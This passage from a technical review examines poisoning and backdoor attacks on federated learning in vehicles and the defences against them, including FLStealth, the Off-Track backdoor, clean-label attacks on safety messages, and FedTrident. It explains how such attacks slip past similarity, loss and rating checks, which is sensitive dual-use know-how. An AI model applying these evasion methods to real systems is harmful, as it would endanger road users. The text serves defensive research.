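DARCS drops the lowest-ranked 25% of eligible vehicles before it tests any updates, and only 20% of the fleet was malicious. If attackers have the lowest scores, this step alone could remove all of them. The accuracy record could put them at the bottom even if the Z-score and direction tests flag nobody, because a model spoiled by noise should do badly on the validation data. Gradient ascent is less certain to lower a vehicle's rank. If each update is one small training step, a malicious vehicle's model stays close to the shared one and may be only slightly less accurate.

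No experiment removed only selection. The closest test used Z-scores and cosine similarity but left out reliability scores, adaptive thresholds and the cross-cluster check. This version lost about 8 points under noise, so the missing parts together contributed 5 to 7. Removing adaptive thresholds lowered performance by about 4 points, and removing the cross-cluster check lowered it by about 3. If those losses add up, selection and reliability weighting contributed little, but they may not, because two components can stop the same attack and selection was active in both removal tests.

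Selection would also work unevenly, because each cluster head ranks only its own members. Suppose clusters of four form at random from 25 vehicles, five of them malicious, and each cluster head drops one member. About 45% of clusters contain exactly one attacker, which a perfect ranking would remove. About 17% contain two or more, so at least one remains. The other 38% contain none, so the cluster head drops an honest vehicle.

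A simulation with more attackers would be informative. If 40% of a large group is malicious and a perfect ranking removes the lowest quarter, attackers still make up 20% of the vehicles that reach the detection tests, which is the share the published simulations started with. An equally useful experiment would keep 20% of vehicles malicious but let every eligible vehicle take part.

### False alarms and temporary exclusion

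HaghighiFard and Coleri address false alarms on honest vehicles by making exclusion temporary. A blocked vehicle can try again after five rounds, whereas FedTrident can permanently exclude a vehicle based on its rating. DARCS is also more lenient than the 2024 version about changes in direction, since it reuses the vehicle's previous parameters instead of blocking the vehicle.

Even short blocks add up. If an honest vehicle has a probability $q$ of a false alarm each time it takes part, and each alarm costs that round and the next five, its share of useful rounds is

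$$\frac{1-q}{1+5q}.$$

An honest vehicle contributes to 76% of rounds if 5% of its attempts trigger a false alarm, but to only 40% if 20% do. HaghighiFard and Coleri report accuracy and convergence times but not how many honest vehicles DARCS blocked, so the actual loss of honest contributions is unknown.

Selection can then turn a temporary exclusion into a lasting one. Each missed round lowers the vehicle's historical accuracy and contribution frequency relative to the others. Once its score falls into the lowest quarter, the cluster head stops accepting its updates, so it cannot improve that score. It returns only if other vehicles leave, are blocked or fall behind it. A newcomer to an established cluster can have the same problem from its first round.

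A vehicle arriving from an icy road is especially at risk, because the change in its update's direction may lead the cluster head to replace its new parameters with older ones from dry roads. If its past accuracy has been high, its threshold may have shrunk to 0.2, so even a fall in similarity from 0.95 to 0.70 would trigger the replacement. The cluster head could reserve a few places in each round for low-ranked vehicles and give their updates a small fixed weight. Attackers would get some of those places, but honest vehicles could rebuild their records.

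## Poisoned updates that pass the checks: trajectory prediction and safety messages

The attackers in the DARCS simulations added large noise or reversed their gradients, which a well-designed test of an update's length or direction can detect. Other work on vehicles deals with poisoning designed to look normal. In one case, vehicles predict the path ahead from a camera image, and malicious updates stay close to honest ones. In the other, vehicles learn to recognise hostile radio messages, and the poisoned training examples keep their original labels.

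### Predicting a car's path from a camera image

Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in 14 European countries. For each image, the network predicts 17 points along the car's path. The loss is the average error over these points. It has no upper limit, because a predicted point can be any distance from the true one, whereas a classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%.

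The simulation had 40 vehicles, four of them malicious. A central server picked ten vehicles at random in each of 30 rounds. Every vehicle had 60 new images per round, because a real car may have to delete old images to make room. Garg and colleagues ran each pairing of attack and defence ten times and scored it by the shared model's test loss, averaged over the last ten rounds.

They also introduced an attack called FLStealth, in which a malicious vehicle trains twice. It first trains an honest model $\theta_H$, then a malicious model $\theta_B$ that minimises

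$$-\kappa\,\ell(\theta_B) + \text{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B).$$

The first term rewards a high prediction loss $\ell$. The second penalises distance from the honest model, measured as the mean squared difference between the two models' parameters. The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between the terms and was $10^{-9}$ in the experiments. At that value, changing every parameter by 0.001 adds $10^{-6}$ to the second term, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the prediction loss by more than 1,000.

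The simpler attacks were label flipping, gradient ascent and model shuffling. Path prediction has no classes to swap, so label flipping multiplied the true paths by −100. Model shuffling reordered rows of the model's weight matrices in a way meant to keep the model's own loss nearly unchanged. Garg and colleagues mention five untargeted attacks but give scores for only these three and FLStealth.

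| Defence | No attack | Label flipping | Gradient ascent | Shuffling | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 3.11 | 7.92 | 250 | 4.40 | 342 billion |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 7.55 | 3.18 | 3.26 million |
| PCA Defense | 3.26 | 3.40 | 4.74 | 3.19 | 2.19 billion |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.13 | 484 |
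| LFR | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.99 | 3.07 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defense | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 4.44 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

PCA Defense looks for outliers along the directions in which the updates vary most. LFR, from Minghong Fang and colleagues, measures how the combined model's loss changes when the server leaves out an update. Loss Defense measures the loss of each vehicle's model before averaging, and LossFusion combines LFR and Loss Defense. All four exclude four updates in every round. Garg and colleagues also set Krum and Multi-Krum for four attackers. This favours the defences, because a real server would not know the number of attackers.

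Small differences in the table may be chance. Krum, for instance, scored better under label flipping than with no attack at all.

### Why closeness to honest models was not enough

FLStealth did the most damage to defences that accept updates resembling those of other clients or the server's own. FLTrust compares each update's direction with that of the server's update and scales all updates to the same length. A model trained to stay close to an honest one can pass the direction test, and equalising lengths does little to weaken the attack because it gains little from longer updates.

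The trimmed mean had a further problem, because it dropped only two updates at each end. If $X$ of the ten vehicles drawn are malicious, then

$$P(X \ge 3) = \frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{36}{7} + \binom{4}{4}\binom{36}{6}}{\binom{40}{10}} \approx 0.042.$$

Three or more attackers therefore take part in about 4% of rounds. The chance of at least one such round in a run is $1-(1-0.042)^{30}$, or about 72%. If three attackers push a parameter beyond the honest values in the same direction, trimming removes two and leaves the third in the average. This can only be part of the explanation, because FLStealth keeps its parameters near honest ones, so even a single attacker's values can fall inside the range that trimming preserves.

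The score of 3.26 million is also an average over ten runs. A single run with a score of about 33 million could account for nearly all of it, and Garg and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

A loss in the millions would be obvious to anyone who used the model, and the server could return to an earlier version. Krum's result is arguably more worrying, because its score rose 52%, from 3.56 to 5.42, and such a model might still appear to work. Krum and Multi-Krum probably limited the damage because they can discard all four attackers' updates, whatever their direction. Their formal guarantee did not apply, since Krum needs more than ten updates to tolerate four attackers.

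### Testing the loss before and after averaging

Loss Defense stopped FLStealth completely, with a score of 3.03 with and without the attack. FLStealth does its damage by raising the loss, which is what Loss Defense measures. However, Garg and colleagues did not tune the attack to evade this defence. They note that a smaller $\kappa$ would make the malicious model harder to detect, but also less harmful.

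Loss Defense failed against shuffling, scoring 4.44 compared with 4.40 for no defence. A shuffled model can predict paths well by itself but combine badly with the others, because the same position in its weight matrix no longer has the same function as in theirs. McMahan and colleagues had found a similar effect when they averaged models trained from different starting points. LFR, which tests the model after averaging, remained effective against shuffling.

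LFR fails in a different way when two attackers' updates partly cancel. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 1, eight honest vehicles send 1, and two attackers send 12 and −9. The average of all ten is 1.1. Leaving out the attacker that sent 12 moves the average to −0.11, and leaving out the one that sent −9 moves it to 2.22, while leaving out an honest vehicle moves it only to 1.11. LFR therefore removes an honest vehicle, and then three more for the same reason. The final average is 1.17, which is further from 1 than the original average. Garg and colleagues observed this kind of failure under both gradient ascent and FLStealth. It was rare, although two or more attackers take part in about 26% of rounds.

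LossFusion runs both tests, obtains two combined models and keeps the one with the lower loss on the server's data, so an untargeted attack has to get past both tests in the same round. No attack in the table raised LossFusion's score above 3.09.

These results depend on how Garg and colleagues divided the images. On average, only one of the ten vehicles drawn is malicious, so a server that always excludes four updates usually discards at least three honest ones. This did no visible harm because each vehicle had a random sample of all the images. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that random division is unrealistic, since consecutive images from a car share the same weather and surroundings. In a real fleet, the updates with the highest loss would often come from vehicles on unusual roads. Honest updates would also differ more, which would make FLStealth harder to detect. The server's test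 images also came from the same dataset, so the loss tests had unusually representative clean data.

### A backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions intact

Garg and colleagues' other attack, the Off-Track Attack, is a backdoor. Malicious vehicles add a small visual mark to some of their training images and change the recorded path so that the car turns off at the far end. The shared model learns to predict that turn when the mark is present and to predict normally otherwise.

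They measured the effect by testing each model on ordinary images and on the same images with the mark added. The true path was the same in both cases, and each score is an average over five runs.

| Defence | Loss on ordinary images | Loss with the mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| PCA Defense | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
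| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defense | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

The paper prints a difference of 0.33 for LFR, but its two scores are 0.39 apart.

The differences are a poor measure of the backdoor. The attack changes only the far end of the path, so averaging over all 17 points makes its effect look small. But the mark also covers part of the image, which might increase a clean model's loss too. Garg and colleagues give no scores for a clean model on marked images, so it is unclear how much of the 0.33 comes from the backdoor. In individual predictions under Multi-Krum, the model still turned as the attackers intended, even though the difference was only 0.06. They also tested a photograph of a road in Singapore in which a person displays the mark on a computer screen, and a copy with the person edited out. A model trained with LossFusion predicted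 a reasonable path on the edited copy, but on the original it steered right, the opposite of the intended direction.

Garg and colleagues at one point call Loss Defense and LossFusion effective against the backdoor, but conclude that no existing defence effectively countered it. Their conclusion fits the photograph better than that claim does. The loss tests miss the backdoor because they use ordinary images, on which the poisoned model is accurate. Similarity tests fail because most of a malicious vehicle's images are unaltered, so its update resembles an honest one.

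A backdoor may also need to pass the checks only once, because every vehicle starts the next round from the shared model. Honest updates can then carry the backdoor too, so the attackers' updates stand out less. The server receives about 30 malicious updates in a 30-round run. If a defence caught each one independently with 95% probability, it would have only a 21% chance of catching them all. Honest training might gradually erase a backdoor that entered early, but the attackers can keep renewing it.

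Experiments on network intrusion detection suggest that the problem is not specific to images. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested defences that compare clients with a model trained on clean server data. They simulated ten clients, two of them malicious, and repeated each experiment six times. The trigger was a shift in some features of the network traffic, and the attackers wanted the model to classify the shifted traffic as harmless. With a large shift, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with no defence, 93% with FLTrust and 97% with RepGuard, their own method. With a shift a tenth as large, the rates were 40%, 23% and 10%. The defences therefore helped against the weak backdoor but not the strong one, although on another traffic dataset FLTrust cut a strong backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 58.6%.

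Tusar and Sazid then gave RepGuard the attackers' exact trigger, so that the server could test each model on triggered examples. At a moderate shift, this reduced the attack's success rate from 49% to 12%. A real server would not know the trigger, and they argue that earlier studies of this kind of defence reported near-zero attack success because those studies assumed it would. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual examples, did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded 73% of the time at the strongest setting.

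A server could test models on more demanding scenes instead. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *Poster: FedWM-Guard*, consider driving systems that predict how a whole scene will develop over several seconds and plan from that prediction. A poisoned model might predict the next moment correctly and go wrong only several steps later, for example by leaving an obstacle out of the predicted scene. In their proposal, the server would run each vehicle's model on hidden test scenes and check the longer predictions for errors and unsafe distances. It would then repeat the test on the combined model, in case several harmless-looking updates add up to a harmful one. The hidden scenes would have to include a backdoor's trigger, or something similar, to expose it, so the design adds new scenes when cars on the road report predictions that repeatedly differ from what their sensors later detect. The poster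 presents a design and an evaluation plan but no results.

### Safety messages and learning without a server

Vehicles regularly broadcast safety messages that give their position, speed and acceleration. An attacker can flood the radio channel with such messages, so each vehicle needs a classifier that separates malicious messages from benign ones. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, trained these classifiers on simulated morning traffic with 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data. The dataset contains 64,779 messages, each with 22 features.

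There is no server or edge node, so vehicles average their models with those of their neighbours. Without an attack, this exchange raised average accuracy from 68% to 80% and the weakest vehicle's accuracy from 47% to 70%.

Poisoning spread through the same exchange. Demir and colleagues flipped every label at the 25 vehicles whose own models were most accurate, and average accuracy across the network fell to 74%. When they poisoned 47 vehicles, half of those that had data, it fell to 66%. Vehicles then did worse than if they had trained alone on clean data.

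A follow-up used the same traffic but targeted attacks. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, relabelled malicious messages as benign at the vehicles with the most connections. They then measured how often vehicles across the network mistook a malicious message for a benign one:

| Vehicles poisoned | Half of the malicious labels flipped | All flipped |
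|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46.2% | 55.1% |
| 47 | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| 70 | 67.9% | 84.5% |

A vehicle training alone on clean data made this mistake 23% of the time. The paper seems to have swapped two columns by mistake in the rows containing the 67.2% and 67.9% figures, so those figures are corrected here.

The follow-up also tested a backdoor triggered by particular position values. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning a tenth of its data made it accept 94% of malicious messages containing the trigger. When vehicles exchanged models, attacking ten of them led to an average acceptance rate of just over 20% across the network, and attackers had to target 70 vehicles to reach 90%. Demir and colleagues conclude that exchanging models makes the network more resilient.

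That conclusion depends on which vehicles one counts. Suppose all 94 vehicles trained alone, ten were poisoned, and each behaved like the vehicle in the single-vehicle test. The ten would accept 94% of triggered messages and the other 84 about 1.5%, for an average of 11%. When vehicles exchanged models, the average was about twice that. Some of the difference may be ordinary error, which can't be ruled out because Demir and colleagues do not report the shared model's acceptance rate without an attack. Still, exchanging models probably dilutes the backdoor in poisoned vehicles but exposes clean vehicles to it.

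They proposed a filter for each attack. Against label flipping, a vehicle groups its messages into two clusters and flags any benign-labelled message that lies closer to the malicious centre. At the setting they chose, the filter caught 78% of the altered messages but also flagged 27% of the unaltered ones. If both rates apply to their test set of 1,582 messages, 443 of them altered, the filter would flag about 346 altered and 308 unaltered messages. This setting used cluster centres computed with the pre-attack labels, which a real vehicle might not have. Removing the flagged messages improved the detection of malicious messages by an average of 23%.

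Against the backdoor, the filter removes messages whose position values are unusually far from the median, which improved detection by an average of 38%. Demir and colleagues applied it only to the position features, the ones they had attacked. The result therefore relies partly on information that a defender would normally lack, as with the trigger that Tusar and Sazid gave to RepGuard.

### Poisoned features with unchanged labels

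A filter that looks for wrong labels may be less effective against an attacker who never changes a label. Severi, Boboila and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) that such clean-label attacks can plant backdoors in network traffic classifiers. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues have since applied clean-label attacks to the same vehicle messages in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*.

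In their attack, a compromised vehicle alters a tenth of its benign messages, giving the most informative features extreme values typical of malicious messages. It keeps the "benign" labels even though they no longer fit the altered messages, so the classifier learns to treat that pattern as harmless.

Attack success is the share of malicious test messages, altered in the same way, that the classifier accepts as benign. Without a defence, attack success rose markedly as more vehicles were compromised. Accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the attack.

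This attack could be harder to carry out on the road than in the test. The test overwrites the chosen features in the data, but a real attacker's messages would need to have those feature values while still flooding the channel. Severi and colleagues note that real constraints on network data often make such classifiers very difficult to poison.

Sagduyu and colleagues propose a defence that gives every benign-labelled message a suspicion score, a weighted sum of five signals:

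| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How much closer the message is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one | 1.75 |
| Extreme values | How many features reach the top of the range seen in malicious messages | 1.25 |
| Duplicates | How many nearly identical messages there are | 0.75 |
| Neighbours | The share of the 11 most similar messages labelled malicious | 0.5 |
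| Loss | How badly the "benign" label fits the model's prediction | 0.5 |

The vehicle converts the total into a Z-score and flags messages that score at least 2.25. It relabels the most suspicious ones as malicious, up to a fixed number, and may remove some of the others. With this defence, attack success stayed low and ordinary accuracy was unaffected.

The signals closely match the attack. For example, overwriting many messages with the same values creates duplicates, so an attacker who varied the values would weaken that signal. The threshold also has the same limitation as the Z-score test in DARCS. Equally suspicious messages can score at most 3 when they make up a tenth of the benign-labelled messages, as in the experiment, and they cannot reach the threshold of 2.25 once their share exceeds about 16.5%. An attack that poisoned a larger share of these messages might therefore escape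 detection, although it could also reduce ordinary accuracy more visibly.

### The attack and defence game

Acting has drawbacks for both the attacker and the defender, so Sagduyu and colleagues ask when each would do it. Sagduyu and Erpek had studied a similar question for wireless signals with Yi Shi in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023), where the defender chose which clients to admit. In the vehicular game, the defender decides whether to run the filter and the attacker decides whether to attack.

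Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the defence and $r_D$ its success rate with it. Attacking costs $c_A$ and defending costs $c_D$. For illustration, take $r_A = 0.8$, $r_D = 0.2$, $c_A = 0.5$ and $c_D = 0.3$. Each cell shows the defender's payoff, followed by the attacker's:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −0.5, −0.3 | −0.3, 0 |
| Do not defend | −0.8, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

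No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always runs the filter, the attacker stops attacking. The defender then has no reason to pay for the filter, and without it attacking becomes profitable again. In equilibrium, each side acts at random with a probability that leaves the other indifferent:

$$p_{\text{attack}} = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5, \qquad p_{\text{defend}} = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5.$$

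The attacker's average payoff is then zero and the defender's is −0.4.

Halving the cost of the defence to 0.15 would halve the probability of an attack to 0.25. The computing part of that cost may be much lower in practice, since the filters that Demir and colleagues tested ran in under a second. Wrongly relabelling or removing honest messages could do more harm, but the payoffs do not include it. A better filter also makes attacks rarer in this range, but it cannot eliminate them, because attacks stop only when $c_A$ is at least $r_A$, the success rate without any defence.

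The model also holds the cost of an attack fixed, however many vehicles are compromised. Compromising 40 cars would normally cost more than compromising one, unless a single software flaw gives access to them all.

A more serious problem is that each vehicle runs the filter on its own data before sending its update. This can protect a vehicle if only its data have been tampered with, but an attacker who controls the software can skip the filter. Neighbours receive only the model, so they cannot tell whether the filter ran. In the example, $r_D$ would then rise to 0.8, the same as $r_A$, and the defence would have no benefit. The attacker would always attack and gain 0.3, while the defender would lose 0.8. The two filters from Demir and colleagues have the same weakness.

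### Letting neighbours check the model

Vehicles could instead inspect the models they receive. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) tested this for image classifiers trained without a server. In a network of 16 participants with one attacker and no defence, the backdoor worked more than 60% of the time on average, and more than 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours.

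In the ARGUS defence, each participant searches every received model for a small image pattern that makes the model choose a particular class. Uneven data can produce false alarms, because a model trained mostly on one class is easily pushed towards it. A participant that finds a suspicious pattern therefore requests the findings of the sender's other neighbours. Their patterns should be similar if the model contains a real backdoor, but should otherwise look random and differ from one another. The participant rejects the model only when enough neighbours report a similar pattern, and eventually excludes senders whose models it keeps rejecting. ARGUS reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 70% to below 7%.

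Biswas and colleagues designed the search to find small patches in images, so it would need changes for safety messages with 22 numerical features. Each participant also needs several honest neighbours and must be able to contact its neighbours' neighbours. A car on a quiet road may have only one other vehicle in range, and in moving traffic the witnesses may drive away before they can answer.

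## Detecting, excluding and undoing: FedTrident for road-condition recognition

FedTrident, which Liu and Papadimitratos published in March 2026, defends against label flipping in models that classify road surfaces from camera images. A central server does the checking, so the defence does not depend on which neighbours a vehicle has in range. The server detects poisoned models, excludes vehicles that keep sending them, and subtracts what an excluded vehicle has already added to the shared model.

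### Calling a flooded road dry

A car that recognises standing water ahead can slow down and adjust its traction control before it gets there. To make cars mistake standing water for a dry road, the attackers relabel their images of water as "dry". In two other tasks, they relabel gravel as asphalt and severely uneven roads as smooth. They agree among themselves on which labels to change, but they cannot influence which vehicles the server picks for a round.

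Ordinary accuracy counts every mistake equally, although calling ice dry is more dangerous than calling a wet road dry. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They rank the friction classes from safest to most dangerous: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice. Taking class $i$ for class $j$ then has the weight

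$$d_{i,j} = \left(\frac{e}{2}\right)^{|i-j|},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. A correct answer has weight 1. Calling wet dry has weight 1.36, calling water dry 1.85 and calling ice dry 4.64. If $n_{i,j}$ is the number of test images of class $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$, the safety-weighted accuracy is

$$\text{GAS} = \frac{\sum_i n_{i,i}}{\sum_i\sum_j d_{i,j}\,n_{i,j}}.$$

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. If the other ten show wet roads that it labels dry, it scores $90/(90+13.6)$, or 87%. If they show icy roads that it labels dry, it scores $90/(90+46.4)$, or 66%.

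The weights don't depend on the direction of a mistake. Calling a dry road icy also has weight 4.64, although the car would only drive too slowly. Applying the extra weight only when the predicted class is safer than the true one would fix this. The ranking is also hard to justify for a combined task with 27 combinations of friction, material and unevenness. If the classes are numbered from 1 to 27, confusing class 1 with class 27 weighs as much as about 2,900 correct answers.

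### What flipped labels do to the output layer

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* derives why flipped labels mainly affect two of them. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal at neuron $i$ for one image is

$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The weights leading into the neuron change in proportion to this signal and against its sign. Suppose the model sees a photograph of water and gives 0.7 to water, 0.1 to dry and 0.05 to each of the other four classes:

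| Neuron | Honest vehicle (label "water") | Malicious vehicle (label "dry") |
|---|---|---|
| Water | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Dry | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Each of the others | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The two vehicles' updates push the water and dry neurons in opposite directions and agree on the rest. As the shared model gets better at recognising water, the malicious vehicle's signals at those two neurons grow, while signals at the other neurons shrink for all vehicles.

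In the whole model this contrast almost disappears. In an experiment on small photographs, one client trained a ResNet-18 network twice, first honestly and then with cats relabelled as dogs or dogs as cats (the paper describes it both ways). The two updates compare as follows:

| Part of the update | Norm, honest | Norm, poisoned | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
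| Output layer | 73 | 100 | 69° |
| Cat and dog neurons | 23 | 64 | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 55 | 66 | 18° |

A rule such as Krum, which compares whole updates, would have to notice a difference of less than half a degree.

### From FLARE to FedTrident

FLARE, the defence in the 2025 paper on road conditions, applies this finding to vehicles. For each output neuron, the server adds up the sizes of all vehicles' changes to it. It treats the two neurons with the largest totals as the attack's source and target, and looks for outliers among the vehicles' changes to those two. The server blacklists any vehicle it flags more than a set number of times. The count never goes down, so occasional false alarms can eventually get an honest vehicle blacklisted.

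FLARE finds the outliers with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that determines the number of groups from the data. Liu and Papadimitratos chose it over a method that always forms two groups because some rounds contain no attacker and so have no poisoned group.

FLARE helped only moderately. The tests used 40 vehicles, 12 of them malicious, with eight taking part in each round. On friction, the attack cut ResNet-18's source recall from 76.7% to 50.8% with no defence, and FLARE raised it to 56.6%. On unevenness, FLARE raised it only from 46.7% to 47.8%. The small rounds may be part of the reason, since half or more of the eight vehicles are malicious in about 17% of random draws. These figures are rough. In several rows, source recall and attack success rate add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for a single model because no image can count towards both.

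DEFEND, which Liu and Papadimitratos published in December 2025, replaced HDBSCAN with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and gives each point a probability of belonging to each. DEFEND also replaced the count with a rating that can recover. FedTrident keeps the mixture model and the rating, adds a test of direction and a penalty that grows with repeated detections, and removes past contributions.

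### Finding the two neurons and splitting the vehicles

Let $\Delta_{k,l}$ be the change that vehicle $k$ made to the parameters of output neuron $l$, compared with the shared model it started from. FedTrident adds up the lengths of these changes and measures how far the vehicles disagree about direction:

$$A_l = \sum_k \|\Delta_{k,l}\|, \qquad I_l = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \cos(\Delta_{k,l},\mu_l),$$

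where $M$ is the number of vehicles in the round and $\mu_l$ their average change to that neuron. The score is

$$S_l = A_l\,(1 + I_l),$$

and the two neurons with the highest scores become the suspected source and target.

For example, five vehicles might all change the "fresh snow" neuron by (3, 4). Three of them are honest and also change the "water" neuron by (3, 4), while the other two, which are attackers, change it by (−3, −4). Both neurons have $A_l = 25$, so DEFEND, which uses only magnitudes, could not distinguish them. For fresh snow, $I_l$ is 0 and the score stays at 25. For water, the cosines with the average are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, so $I_l$ is 0.8 and the score rises to 45.

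FedTrident sets $I_l$ to 0, the value for perfect agreement, when the vehicles' average update is zero and so has no direction. This can happen when the vehicles disagree most, for example if three send (3, 4) and three send (−3, −4).

The server next sorts the vehicles into two groups by fitting a Gaussian mixture to their changes to the two suspected neurons. It treats the denser group as poisoned because attackers who flip the same labels tend to send similar changes. It then averages the models in the other group with equal weights.

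The fit uses very few data points. In ResNet-18, two output neurons have 1,026 parameters in total, but each round supplies updates from only 20 vehicles. Fully describing how these parameters vary together takes over half a million values per group, so the software must simplify the description heavily. Liu and Papadimitratos do not say how. The good results suggest that the two groups were usually far enough apart for the simplification not to matter.

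As an optional next step, the server measures the new model's source recall and attack success rate for the suspected classes, and returns to the previous model if either has worsened by more than 10 points. This check needs a trusted set of labelled images, and the paper doesn't describe a separate one for this purpose.

The published procedure also updates the comparison values when the server rejects a model. If recall falls from 80% to 50%, the server rejects the model but records 50% for the next comparison. An equally poisoned model then passes in the next round because its recall is no lower than the recorded value. Keeping the values of the last accepted model would prevent this. The server should also compare the same pair of classes each time, because the suspected pair can change between rounds.

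### Three detections in a row

Excluding vehicles by their history was not new. FLDetector, which Zaixi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts each client's next update from its last one:

$$\hat g_k^{\,t} = g_k^{\,t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model and $H$ an estimate of how gradients change as the model moves. As *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes it, FLDetector flags clients whose real and predicted models differ strongly over several rounds. The server then removes them and trains the shared model again from the beginning.

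Like the direction test in DARCS, this is poorly suited to vehicles because a consistent attacker can look more predictable than an honest car that has just reached an icy road. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients correctly during training, and attributed the failures of such defences to uneven data.

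FedTrident bases its record on the grouping instead. Each vehicle has a rating $r_k$ between 0 and 1, which changes whenever it takes part:

$$r_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(r_k + 0.05,\ 1) & \text{if the server accepts its model} \\ \max(r_k - 0.15\,c_k,\ 0) & \text{if the server flags it,} \end{cases}$$

where $c_k$ is the number of detections in a row, including this one. Ratings start at 0.80, and a vehicle that reaches 0 is out for the rest of the training. A vehicle flagged every time goes from 0.80 to 0.65, then to 0.35, then to 0. One that has earned the full rating of 1 survives three detections in a row with 0.10 left and goes out on the fourth.

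A vehicle flagged in one of every four participations loses 0.15 and earns it back in the other three, so FedTrident never excludes it. DEFEND has the same starting value and reward but a fixed penalty of 0.20. The table shows how many participations each system needs to exclude a vehicle, if the first detection comes at its first participation:

| The server flags the vehicle | DEFEND | FedTrident |
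|---|---|---|
| Every time | 4 | 3 |
| Every second time | 9 | 15 |
| Every third time | 19 | 40 |
| Every fourth time | 49 | never |

FedTrident therefore excludes persistent attackers sooner than DEFEND does, but intermittent ones later. With 20 of 100 vehicles in each round, a vehicle takes part about 12 times in 60 rounds. An attacker flagged every second time would usually still be taking part when training ends under FedTrident, but not under DEFEND. It could achieve this by poisoning only every second update, which halves the number of poisoned updates it sends.

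To keep these ratings, FedTrident links a vehicle's contributions within one training task through its pseudonym certificate and leaves separate tasks unlinkable.

### Subtracting an excluded vehicle's contributions

By the time the server excludes a vehicle, some of its poisoned models may have passed the screening and entered the average. FedTrident tries to remove them without retraining. For each vehicle, the server keeps a running total of the changes it accepted. When it excludes vehicle $a$, it computes

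$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M_a}\sum_{t} \big(w_a^{t} - w^{t-1}\big),$$

where the sum covers the rounds in which it accepted $a$'s model, and $M_a$ is the average number of accepted vehicles in those rounds. This form of machine unlearning is cheap. The server stores one total per vehicle, the size of the model itself, which for ResNet-18 is 42.65 megabytes, or about 4.3 gigabytes for 100 vehicles.

The pseudocode divides by the number of vehicles taking part instead of the number whose models were accepted. If the server accepted 14 of 20 models, each had a weight of 1/14, so dividing by 20 removes only 70% of the poison.

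Even the correct formula is an approximation, because it doesn't account for the extra weight the other vehicles get when one is left out of the average. Suppose five vehicles, including one attacker, changed a parameter by 1 on average, and the attacker changed it by −3. The other four changed it by 8 in total, so their average is 2, but the formula gives $1 + 3/5 = 1.6$. With 20 vehicles, it gives 1.15 instead of 1.21. Liu and Papadimitratos accept this error because it becomes small in rounds with many vehicles.

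They also omit a correction for later training, which started from the poisoned model. Suppose an attacker shifted a parameter by −0.2 and honest vehicles have since brought it halfway back, leaving an error of −0.1. Subtracting the original −0.2 then produces an error of +0.1, which is just as large. In a neural network, the later changes can also affect other parameters, which the subtraction does not correct. The paper argues that the omitted correction is smaller when the server excludes an attacker early. If so, subtraction works better against a persistent attacker, whom FedTrident catches quickly, than against an intermittent one, whose contributions may have influenced 50 rounds of training.

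### Test results

The tests used real road photographs taken from vehicles. Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, with 20 taking part in each of 60 rounds. They trained six small networks on friction, material and unevenness separately, and also trained three of these networks on the combined task, which has 27 classes.

The attack worked well against plain averaging. For ResNet-18 on friction, source recall fell from 72.28% to 44.88% and the attack success rate rose from 5.84% to 30.85%. The paper gives the same figures under attack, including the overall accuracy of 72.83%, for DeiT-Tiny on material, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. The averages over six networks and three tasks depend less on any one entry, and they show the attack lowering source recall by 42.95 percentage points and raising the attack success rate by 35.69 points.

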